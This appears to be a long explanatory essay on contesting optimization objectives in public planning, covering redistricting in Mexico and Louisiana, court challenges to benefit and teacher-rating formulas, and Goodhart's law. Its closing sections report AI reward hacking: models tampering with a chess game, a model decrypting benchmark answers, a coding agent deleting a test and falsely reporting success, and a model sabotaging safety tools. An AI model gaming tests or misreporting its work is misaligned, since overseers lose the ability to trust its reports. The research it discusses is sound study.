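The timetable separated disputes about the criteria from disputes about the maps. INE's *Acuerdo del Consejo General del Instituto Nacional Electoral* (2022), the decision approving the map, records that the board adopted the criteria on August 27, 2021. The electoral tribunal dismissed lawsuits against them on October 14, two months before INE delivered the first computer-drawn plans on December 16. This sequence stops people from attacking a criterion only because they dislike its result, but it also means that they must object before they can see how it will affect them.

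In the southeastern state of Campeche, the contest to find a lower-cost plan worked for federal districts but gave way to agreement for state ones. INE's *Escenarios de distritación federal que propondrá la DERFE a la JGE* (2022) gives the computer's federal plan a cost of 1.876918, which did not change in either round, and six parties had endorsed the plan by the end. For the state legislature's districts, INE's *Escenarios locales que propondrá la DERFE a la JGE* (2022) lists a plan under criterion 8 with a cost of 9.33, although the computer's plan had a cost of 9.06 and parties had earlier backed another with a cost of 9.23.

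No party filed a complaint against the new federal map, according to *Democratic Integrity* (2023), an electoral newsletter from the Center for U.S.-Mexican Studies. The newsletter takes this as a sign of broad consensus and credits the system's lack of political bias partly to INE ignoring how people vote. The consensus is an achievement in a country with frequent political disputes. It shows that the parties could accept the map, but not that the best-scoring plan won everywhere. A map drawn without voting data can still favor a party, as compact districts do in several US states.

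### Louisiana's two maps

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) depended on a comparison between a state's map and its challengers' maps. The case concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits election practices that result in members of a racial group having "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect representatives of their choice. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), challengers first had to show, usually with an illustrative map, that minority voters could form a majority in another reasonably compact district. They also had to show that minority voters supported the same candidates and that the white majority usually defeated those candidates. A court then considered all the local circumstances.

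About a third of Louisiana's residents are Black, and one of the six districts in its 2022 congressional map had a Black majority. A federal judge found that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, so the legislature drew a new map with two Black-majority districts. The added district ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. The legislature preferred this route to the challengers' version because it protected the Republican incumbents the state considered most important. Other voters then sued, arguing that the legislature had sorted people by race.

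On April 29, 2026, the Court agreed with them, six to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that section 2 had never required the second district, so the state had no sufficient reason to use race in drawing it.

### Opportunity as the output of an algorithm

To reach that conclusion, Alito had to say how much opportunity section 2 guarantees. He reasoned that a voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else lives in the district, which depends on the criteria the state used to draw it. Because computers now generally produce the maps, he described those criteria as the parameters of an algorithm. The algorithm needs a number of districts and a limit on population differences. The legislature can then add and rank other criteria, such as changing the old map as little as possible, keeping counties whole, making districts compact, protecting incumbents or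 helping a political party.

On this reading, minority voters are entitled to "whatever opportunity results from the application of the State's combination of permissible criteria". In effect, the state chooses the criteria, and section 2 guarantees minority voters the result of applying them without regard to race.

Partisan advantage counts as a permissible criterion because *Rucho v. Common Cause* held in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. Alito concluded that courts "must treat partisan advantage like any other race-neutral aim".

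The majority then changed the requirements for a challenger's map. Challengers may not use race as a criterion when they draw it, and it must achieve all of the state's legitimate goals "just as well" as the state's own map, including any target for the number of seats a party wins or for an incumbent's margin of victory. Challengers must separately show that voters divide by race in a way that party affiliation does not explain. Evidence of past discrimination now carries much less weight than evidence of present-day intentional discrimination.

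The earlier Louisiana challengers failed this test. Their maps kept all six incumbents in the districts where they lived, but one map put Julia Letlow, a Republican, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans. Alito wrote that an incumbent "is not protected if he or she will lose re-election".

### The majority's reasons

The constitutional argument starts from the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states from denying the vote because of race. The Court has long read it as covering only intentional discrimination. Congress may pass laws to enforce the amendment, but the majority held that Congress may not use this power to ban maps merely because they affect racial groups differently. Section 2 therefore applies only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

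A rival map can supply that evidence. Suppose a state says it wanted compact districts, whole counties and eight Republican seats. If challengers produce a map that does equally well on all three and also has another majority-Black district, the stated goals do not explain why the state rejected such maps, and race becomes a more likely explanation. Alito gave a similar example, in which a state's own algorithm yields many maps with majority-minority districts and the state cannot justify rejecting them all. This challenge within the objective is sound because it compares what officials did with what they said they wanted.

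The majority also worried that challengers would use section 2 to get around *Rucho*. Where most Black voters support Democrats, a map that hurts Democrats will usually hurt Black voters too, so Democrats could present a complaint about party as one about race. In *Allen v. Milligan*, a 2023 case from Alabama, the Court had upheld a challenge under the old test. Alito said that case was different because Alabama had not claimed a partisan goal.

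Finally, Alito argued that challengers could meet the new burden in practice because experts can generate thousands or millions of maps. If a map exists that meets all the state's goals with greater racial balance, he reasoned, challengers can "easily" find it.

This is too optimistic when a state has many goals. Suppose one race-blind map in ten meets any given goal and the goals are independent. Out of a million maps, 1,000 would meet three goals but only one would meet six. Challengers can do better by having an optimizer search for maps that meet the state's goals, but they are not allowed to tell it to look for a majority-Black district, so they have to hope one turns up. Alito's own example suggests that they can count such districts after a race-blind program has finished, though he did not say exactly what "use" of race the rule forbids. A search that finds nothing may have explored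 too few maps.

### Kagan's circle

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, which Justices Sotomayor and Jackson joined, begins with an imaginary state. One of its six districts is a round county in the middle, where 90 percent of the people are Black. The rest of the state is 90 percent white. Black residents mostly vote for Democrats and white residents mostly for Republicans. The legislature then cuts the county into six slices and puts one in each new district.

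The result depends on the state's stated goal, as a simple example shows. Suppose each district has 100 voters and everyone votes along racial lines. The old map has one Democratic district and five Republican ones. After the county is split up, every district is about 23 percent Black, and Republicans win all six with 77 percent of the vote.

| Goal the state declares | Old map | Sliced map |
|---|---|---|
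| Keep counties whole | Keeps the round county whole | Splits it six ways |
| At least five Republican seats | 5, meets the goal | 6, meets the goal |
| Six Republican seats | 5, misses the goal | 6, meets the goal |

If the state declares either of the first two goals, challengers can submit the old map as their rival plan. If it declares the third, they can't submit any map with a majority-Black district, because that district would elect a Democrat. Raising the target from five seats to six therefore rules out every possible rival plan. Even with the target at five, the challengers would lose at the next step. Race and party coincide exactly in this example, so they could not show a racial division that party doesn't explain.

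Kagan called this an "automatic political-gerrymandering defense". She added that states would not always need a partisan goal. In a district where everyone votes Democratic but racial groups prefer different Democrats, a state could say it wanted to protect an incumbent or keep the core of an old district. A challenger's map would then have to do that equally well.

Kagan's main legal argument was that Congress had already rejected a test of intent. In 1980 the Court had read section 2 as covering only intentional discrimination. Congress responded in 1982 by amending the law to cover any practice that "results in" unequal opportunity, partly because legislatures could nearly always find a race-neutral explanation for a map. Kagan argued that the majority had in effect restored the intent test, though the Court had confirmed the results test only three years earlier in the Alabama case.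 Alito replied that challengers still did not have to prove intent, only to show circumstances that strongly suggest it. Kagan doubted that lower courts would see much difference, since challengers must rule out every other goal the state puts forward.

She also objected to the use of *Rucho*. In that case the Court had conceded that partisan gerrymandering is "incompatible with democratic principles" and held only that federal judges lacked the means to police it. *Callais* made the same practice a goal that challengers must help the state achieve.

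Alito and Kagan disagree most basically about whom to compare minority voters with. Alito compares them with any other voters whom the state's criteria happen to leave outnumbered, such as Republicans in a Democratic district. Kagan compares Black residents with their white neighbors and asks which group can elect the candidates it prefers. The two comparisons would often give the same answer if race and party were unrelated, but they diverge most where race and party are closely linked, which is also where most section 2 cases arise. Kagan's reading fits the word "results" better, while the majority's depends more on its view of what the Constitution lets Congress prohibit.

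Kagan predicted that states would break up many majority-minority districts, including Louisiana's other one, which has had a Black majority since 1983.

### What a rival plan can prove

A challenger in Mexico can give up a little compactness for a large improvement in population balance, because only the total score matters. In a *Callais* case, the rival map has to match the state's on every goal, so a map that falls slightly short on one fails even if it is far better on the others. A state can therefore make its map harder to challenge by adding goals. Mexico's board also had to adopt its criteria before anyone drew a map. The U.S. Supreme Court did not require states to do the same, although Alito noted that Louisiana had been open about its aims from the beginning. If a state may describe its goals after someone sues, it can choose goals that its map already meets.

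Requiring states to publish their goals and rankings in advance would fix that problem. It might also restrain a few legislatures, because some goals would be embarrassing to state. But a state that openly announced a target of six Republican seats would still win in court, and its Black voters would still have no rival map to offer. A better search can't help them because they object to the target itself. In Utah, by contrast, the voters who sued persuaded a judge to reject the legislature's fairness test altogether.

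Indigenous communities in Mexico also had to work outside the contest, because they could not submit plans and the cost function did not include their views. In 2016 the electoral tribunal ordered INE to consult them, as the constitution required, but INE did so at only one stage and did not explain how it would weigh their opinions against a party's plan. By the next round, INE's rules required every later party proposal to preserve any change INE had accepted from the consultation on the first plan, regardless of the change's effect on the score.

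## Challenging the objective itself

A voter at km 10 who thinks the county should shorten the longest trip gains nothing by submitting a site with a lower average. That voter needs to make a *challenge to the objective*, arguing that the criteria, weights or data are wrong. The voters who sued in Utah won such a challenge in court, and Boston's families won one by protesting. Lawsuits over disability budgets, teachers' jobs and home care show how far US courts usually go. In all three, plaintiffs stopped or exposed a formula, but no judge ruled that its aim was wrong.

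### Five steps and what blocks them

| Step | What the objector needs | What often blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a formula decided | A notice that says so and gives reasons | A letter that gives only the result |
| Obtain the specification and data | The formula, its manual and the records behind it | Trade secrets, copyright, other people's privacy |
| Reproduce the result | Working software, or enough detail to rebuild it | Missing data, the cost of an expert |
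| Show what the criteria do | A second run with other criteria and the same data | No way to run alternatives |
| Find a forum that can change the criteria | A court, agency or legislature with that power | Short deadlines, officials who can only correct errors |

Many people never get past the first step. A refusal letter can look the same whether it results from a caseworker's judgment or a software error. KFF Health News reports that Michigan refused a seriously ill woman's application for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. A lawyer who helped her overturn the refusal blamed an IT error.

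Secrecy is the usual obstacle at the second step. Texas exempts trade secrets from its public records law, and the definition quoted by the Texas Attorney General includes "any formula" that gives a business an advantage over competitors that don't have it.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. The voter at km 10 travels 10 km if the county minimizes the average trip and 5 km if it minimizes the longest trip, so the choice of objective accounts for half of that voter's trip. If no reasonable objective would have shortened the trip much, the voter's complaint would be that the county opened only one polling place, and changing the objective wouldn't help.

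### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho pays for services that let about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Each year an assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, and a program turns the answers into a budget. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), federal judge B. Lynn Winmill described the calculation for one participant. The program started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments for her other needs.

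After the state cut budgets in 2011, participants sued. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents them, writes in its case summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the state's health department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets". Another of their lawyers told Courthouse News that the department had shown nobody the formula until the participants sued. Winmill blocked the cuts, and the *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) later gave every applicant and participant the right to inspect and copy the budget methods.

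Once the lawyers could examine the tool, they found that the department had built it from poor data. The department had started with 3,512 records but used only 733, about 21 percent, and one region was underrepresented. It needed both a person's assessment and the claims Medicaid had paid, so the tool seems to have used past spending as a proxy for need. That choice is open to the same objection as using health costs to identify patients who need extra care, but Winmill did not rule on it.

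The ruling relied on evidence of errors. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. The department had never counted them, and it had not updated the tool each year as it knew it should. In earlier years, staff had reconsidered budgets on request and raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. The department replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", an objection that also applies to the voter at km 10.

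Appeals did little to correct these errors. Participants had to show that their "health and safety" required more money, but no rule defined the phrase. The department barred the assessor's scoring booklet from hearings because the publisher held the copyright, even though a few points in the score could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not raise a budget. 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. A manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything," when asked how the department made sure that someone would appeal for a person without help.

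Winmill held that both the unreliable tool and the weak appeals process violated *due process*, the constitutional requirement that government follow fair procedures before taking away someone's life, liberty or property. Benefits that a person already receives count as property. The department had 90 days to submit plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining "health and safety", giving participants access to the booklet and finding a competent helper for each appeal.

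Replacing the formula has proved much harder than defeating it. When the parties settled, they hoped to have a new tool within about two years. The court later set a deadline of June 2022. The department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, but the publisher would not let participants see the manual. A magistrate judge ruled that keeping it from them "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports, and the publisher then stopped working with the state.

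In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt for the delay but credited it with serious efforts. After 13 years on the case, Winmill wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) says that the department has had to go "back to square one" and lists funding linked to the settlement as a possible cut. Meanwhile, participants may keep their budget from the system that preceded the disputed tool, if it was higher.

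### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS. The software compared the growth in students' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest rating. With a standard error of 1.5, a teacher whose class fell 2.97 points short of average growth scored −1.98 and avoided the lowest rating, while a teacher whose class fell 3.03 points short scored −2.02 and received it. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it considered ineffective.

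SAS kept its methods secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. The district refused to recalculate an individual teacher's score after finding a mistake. Doing so would have required it to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

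In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, magistrate judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. In his view, the district had to stop basing dismissals on secret scores if it could not offer a fair way to check them, but SAS did not have to publish its secrets.

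The teachers' attack on the measure itself failed. They argued that the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain classes. But under the constitutional test for this claim, a policy survives if officials could rationally believe that it serves a legitimate purpose. One of the teachers' own experts agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith concluded that governments may "use blunt tools". A county could defend minimizing either the average trip or the longest trip under this test, so the test would not help the voters who lose under either objective.

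The district settled before trial. Education Week (2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers got the result they wanted, but the district could still buy the same kind of score from a vendor with open methods.

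### Arkansas's home-care hours

Nurses in Arkansas once used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should get. In 2016 the state began using a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that most recipients went from about eight hours a day to about five. Those who sued alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

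The formula reportedly contained errors, and small changes in the answers produced wildly different results, according to the AI Incident Database. Its designer, Brant Fries, defended it in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* as a research-backed way to allocate care, though he thought people should have some room to adjust the results. He added that one could argue everybody should get much more care. This is a fair point about the evidence, because a comparison with the nurses' decisions reflects changes in both how the state divided the hours and how many it provided. If the total was too small, a better formula would mostly have moved the cuts to other people.

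In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, decided the case on the narrower ground that officials had not told the public about the nature and significance of the change when they adopted the rule. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the order barred it from using the formula anywhere in the state until it adopted the rule properly.

A defect in public notice is easy to prove, but officials can repair it without changing the formula. The department adopted an emergency rule that kept the formula in use. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court reversed that decision 5-2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018), state law lets an emergency rule last 120 days and requires at least 30 days of public comment for a permanent one. The newspaper also reported that a federal official told the state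 it could not go back to letting nurses decide.

Arkansas later switched to another assessment. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who sued, says the new system classified 30 percent of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. A second lawsuit ended in a settlement of almost $500,000 and an agreement to improve notices and appeals.

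Due process would help even less with most planning decisions. These plaintiffs stood to lose a benefit or a job, but a parent has no property right in a school's start time. The US Supreme Court also held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that people have no constitutional right to individual hearings on a policy that applies to everyone. Utah's voters were better placed to challenge the formula because Proposition 4 explicitly banned favoritism, which gave the judge a standard to compare the formula with. A legislature that wants courts to review an objective should therefore state its purpose separately from the formula.

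### Opening the choice before the software runs

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that programmers often change a policy when they translate it into code, without the public notice that a change in the written rules would require. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system. Citron proposed that agencies publish and test their code, record which rules and facts produced each decision, and make hearing officers explain why they relied on a computer.

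Kroll, Huey and colleagues objected in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding officials to account. Few people can read it, and it may not show how a system behaves. They suggested that agencies commit to a rule in advance and use cryptography to prove they followed it, without full disclosure. This could have helped a Houston teacher who suspected a miscalculation. But people who object to the rule itself need to read it, so for planning software, disclosing the objective, weights and data matters more than disclosing the code.

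In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that agencies buy software much as they buy other goods, even though its design settles policy questions such as what to predict and which errors to tolerate. They want agencies to make these choices through a public process, with help from experts and a record of their reasons. Louisville's bus plan illustrates the problem, since a company's notes on a spreadsheet determined how long each stop would take.

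Idaho's experience suggests a weakness in such procedures beyond the paperwork and delays to useful changes that critics often cite. The department chose the Supports Intensity Scale after a working group had compared three tools. The group included disability organizations and the participants' own lawyers, yet apparently nobody asked whether participants would be allowed to see the manual. The dispute over that contract term later caused the whole plan to fail. Public participation in buying software is therefore much less useful if the agency hasn't first required the vendor to allow inspection.

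Other researchers want the system itself to include ways for people to object. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) collects features that would help, such as explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine a system. Human review usually corrects one result and leaves the formula unchanged. It could do more if the agency had to record why each appeal succeeded and revise the formula when the same reason recurred. Idaho's 62 percent would have been strong evidence that the formula needed revising, but the state abolished that kind of review.

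### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those listed in Annex III. The list covers some but not all uses of AI in civic planning.

| Use | On the list? |
|---|---|
| Granting or reducing public benefits | Yes |
| Evaluating or dismissing workers, including teachers | Yes |
| Assigning students to schools | Yes |
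| Dispatching fire crews | Yes |
| Deciding where to station fire companies | Probably not |
| Drawing districts, placing polling stations or routing school buses | Not by name |

The list includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election, but it exempts those whose output people do not encounter directly. A program that draws districts might therefore be exempt even if someone uses it to help a party. Some planning software may not count as AI at all, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude certain conventional optimization methods.

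Public bodies must assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties would help with the first two steps of a challenge, but they don't give anyone a right to different criteria.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27 delayed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for Annex III systems as December 2, 2027.

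### Who can afford to object

The most serious objection to all these rights is that organized and wealthy people will use them most, often to protect arrangements that already favor them. The protest in Boston, for example, preserved school start times that had served wealthier neighborhoods better, although civil rights groups also opposed the new schedule. People who would lose from a change know what they would lose, while those who would gain may not have noticed. Freezing a plan until a dispute is over also favors the existing arrangement.

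Organized groups can disguise themselves too. *Bolstering Faith with Facts*, a law review article on redistricting commissions, reports that partisan interests in California submitted proposals through public comments that sounded neutral but had a political purpose. In Florida, party experts drew maps that supposedly came from ordinary citizens.

But without formal rights to object, organized groups would still have lobbyists and private meetings. The Idaho case also shows that a legal challenge can serve people with very little power, if someone else pays for it. The injunction restored participants' budgets to their levels before the 2011 cuts. Their lawyers' fees had reached $400,234 by 2016. Spending that much on one person's budget would make little sense, but it came to about $111 for each of the 3,600 people in the program.

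The court made the state pay those fees, but only after four years of work and several victories. Paying for experts at the start would help people with uncertain cases, and the experts would cost less if the agency had to provide working software. The Idaho court has since appointed a special master, Ruby Moore, to help choose the new system and consult the people who use it. Some of them asked for a statewide listening tour and for someone who would "treat us like human beings", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

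Independent commissions are another answer, because they take the decision away from officials who benefit from it. But citizens usually have to volunteer for them, and those who do tend to care about politics already. *Bolstering Faith with Facts* describes how Colleen Mathis, the only independent on Arizona's five-member commission, faced accusations of bias almost immediately, and how the governor tried and failed to remove her. The article recommends comparing a commission's maps with a computer-drawn ensemble, so that the public can judge the work instead of the commissioners' private lives. This would expose an extreme map, but people would still have to agree on which criteria the ensemble should follow and how to apply them. The experts in Utah got very different baselines from what were supposed to be the same rules.

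Choosing participants at random makes it harder for activists to pack a meeting. In 2004 British Columbia invited randomly chosen voters to join an assembly on its electoral system, then drew the members by lot from those who were willing. The assembly recommended a new system, and almost 58 percent of voters backed it in a 2005 referendum, just short of the 60 percent it needed. A similar assembly could debate an objective before anyone knew which plan that objective would produce.

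A random panel works less well when a formula affects only a few people. Idaho's 3,600 participants are about 0.2 percent of the state's population, so a panel of 100 residents would have about an 82 percent chance of including none of them. The organizers could reserve seats for participants, but they would have to decide how many, and the taxpayers who fund the program might want to help decide that number.

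## What stronger optimization does to an incomplete objective

People who challenge an objective often complain that it leaves out something they value. A weak planner may do little harm with such an objective because it changes little. Some AI researchers argue that the harm grows as planners improve. Applied to public planning, their argument has three premises:

1. The objective leaves out something people value.
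2. The omitted good competes with the measured ones for the same money, time or space.
3. A more capable planner raises the measured scores further.

If all three premises hold, a strong enough planner may reduce the omitted good so much that people end up worse off while the score keeps rising. The first premise is true of nearly every civic objective, but the other two are true only in some cases. The conclusion also depends on how far the omitted good can fall.

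### A budget that leaves out parks

Suppose a city divides $30 million a year among road repair (*a*), buses (*b*) and parks (*c*), and residents' total benefit is

ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*

with spending in millions. Because of the logarithms, doubling the budget of any service adds the same benefit, so an extra dollar does the most good where the city spends least. The city has no measure of what parks are worth, so its planner maximizes only ln *a* + ln *b*.

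| Roads, buses, parks ($ million) | Planner's score | Residents' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 22 | 2.77 | 5.86 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 14, 14, 2 | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| 14.9, 14.9, 0.2 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

The city starts out spending too much on parks, so the planner's first changes help everyone. Once spending is equal, each further dollar taken from parks reduces residents' benefit more than it adds to it. The score does not reflect this turning point. The last step in the table raises the score by 0.12 and lowers residents' benefit by 2.18.

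Even with $2 million for parks, residents are slightly better off than at the start. They fall below their starting point only when parks get less than about $1.8 million. So a critic who shows that a planner has gone too far still has to show that the result is worse than the plan it replaced.

### The theorem and its conditions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a scoring formula that counts only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but increasing any one uses up a shared resource. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score, which either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

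According to the theorem, if two conditions hold, the person's benefit eventually falls below any given level, regardless of which attributes the formula includes or what method the robot uses.

The first condition is that the set of possible states providing at least a given level of benefit is always *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns guarantee this when costs and benefits add up separately across attributes, an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, and its benefit relative to its cost shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. The city budget fits because an extra million for roads always costs a million and adds about 1/*a* to residents' benefit.

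The condition fails if residents' benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*. Every dollar is then worth the same wherever it is spent, so the planner can move the entire parks budget to roads and the total stays at 30. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the theorem needs this condition, because when it fails, a robot could maximize some incomplete formulas without pushing the person's benefit ever lower.

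The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If a law reserved $2 million for parks, the benefit would stop falling at 5.97.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with software that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, but the others are costly or very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the formula. As the software optimizes this formula, total benefit rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two of the four goals the formula includes.

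The theorem describes where the process ends but not when the decline begins. A planner that stops early, or has only modest power to change things, might never reach that point. Real civic goods also have limits (a party can't win fewer than zero seats, for example), whereas the theorem's strongest conclusion requires losses that can keep growing.

### When Goodhart's law is mild

Strong optimization can also go wrong when the formula includes the right goods but measures them with error. Suppose a county compares thousands of plans for polling places using estimated travel times. If every estimate is within a minute or two of the truth, the plan with the best score will be a good one. But if a typing error puts one site next to a large apartment block when it is really across a river, a thorough search will probably pick a plan that uses that site, while a hasty search might miss it.

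This is one way to understand *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on how common extreme errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treated the score as the true goal plus an error and distinguished four outcomes that can occur as options are required to score above a rising threshold.

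| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Score and goal stay correlated, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades among the top options, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The benign outcome occurs when the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. If they have variances *V* and *E* and covariance *c*, then for a high threshold *m* the average value of the goal is about

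*m* × (*V* + *c*) / (*V* + *E* + 2*c*)

With variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, this is 0.8*m*, so 80 percent of a very high score is real. Raising the score further still helps.

This reverses when huge errors are much more common than huge successes, because a huge score then probably reflects an error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the average value of the goal to about a quarter of what it was.

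*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down everything they want, training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly, and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The paper concludes that developers need a limit on how far they optimize these systems.

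That is a reasonable argument for caution, but not knowing where the breaking point is does not show that it is close. The mathematical examples also let scores rise without limit, but a county choosing 20 sites from 157 buildings has a best possible score, and staff can visit the 20 chosen sites before the election. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes, more modestly, that the effect of stronger optimization depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. It also cautions that a correlation between a proxy and a goal in ordinary conditions does not establish that maximizing one will maximize the other.

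### Faster traffic and longer commutes

The argument's third premise had experimental support before today's AI systems existed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to favor those that earn more reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, then compared small agents with agents that had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable parameters.

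In one task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Large agents kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 100 km/h while one waits on the ramp. The average speed is about 95 km/h, but if the car merges and all 21 slow to 90, the average falls to 90. The large agents earned a higher reward, while the average commute grew much longer because some passengers never reached their destinations. A polling plan that shortens the average recorded wait by driving some voters away would score well in the same way.

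As the agents grew, performance on the true goal fell for five of the nine rewards, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. Officials who tested a modest planner and then bought a stronger one could therefore get no warning of the drop. A high correlation between reward and goal would not be much reassurance either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where large agents did worse.

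The type of flaw seems to matter. Larger agents did worse with only one of the four rewards that had the right criteria but the wrong weights. They did worse with four of the five that used a substitute criterion, left one out or measured only part of the road network. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and longer training caused harm with one of the other misweighted rewards. Still, the pattern suggests that officials should worry more about a missing criterion than a slightly wrong weight.

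The total of five also depends on what counts as the true goal. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, larger agents reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true goal as the lowest expected cost for a patient short of money, but many patients would prefer the safer treatment. In a simulated epidemic, the larger agent acted early and kept both intensive care use and restrictions low on average. It did worse only because the true goal included a political penalty for imposing rules before people could see the danger. The traffic result is the clearest failure, since hardly anyone would defend it.

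In one of the harmless cases, the video game Riverraid, the reward was for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, but the true goal was the game's own score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points even though the reward was flawed.

### Recent models and the tests they face

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains why strong training encourages it. Developers often train a model to score well with a second program that predicts how much people would like each answer. Early on, a higher predicted rating usually means a better answer. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward answers of a kind that was rare in the second program's training data, and the program rates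 those answers unreliably.

Newer models have also exploited tests directly. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, models had to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. According to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs, while the older o1-preview attempted to in 36 percent. o3 is the stronger model, but the two also differed in training, so capability may not fully explain the gap. Because the models could not win fairly, the experiment also provides little evidence of how often a model cheats when it could.

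Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well its Claude model could find obscure facts on the web. In some cases the model recognized the test and decrypted the answers, so its score there no longer measured skill at searching.

The rate is lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI systems that write software and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent. One agent, assigned to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test it could not convert and then reported the conversion complete.

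A district map's score is harder to fake, because anyone with the census data can recalculate it. The danger is greater if the AI system that draws the map also cleans the data, runs the evaluation and writes the summary for officials. It could then drop a neighborhood that lowers the score from the data, as that agent dropped the awkward test.

Reward hacking may also spread to other behavior. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a paper Anthropic published in November 2025 described an experimental model, trained on real coding tasks, that began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools. Nobody had trained or told it to do either. The paper's title attributes this to reward hacking. But the experiment doesn't show that a model would do the same after learning to exploit a flawed bus schedule.

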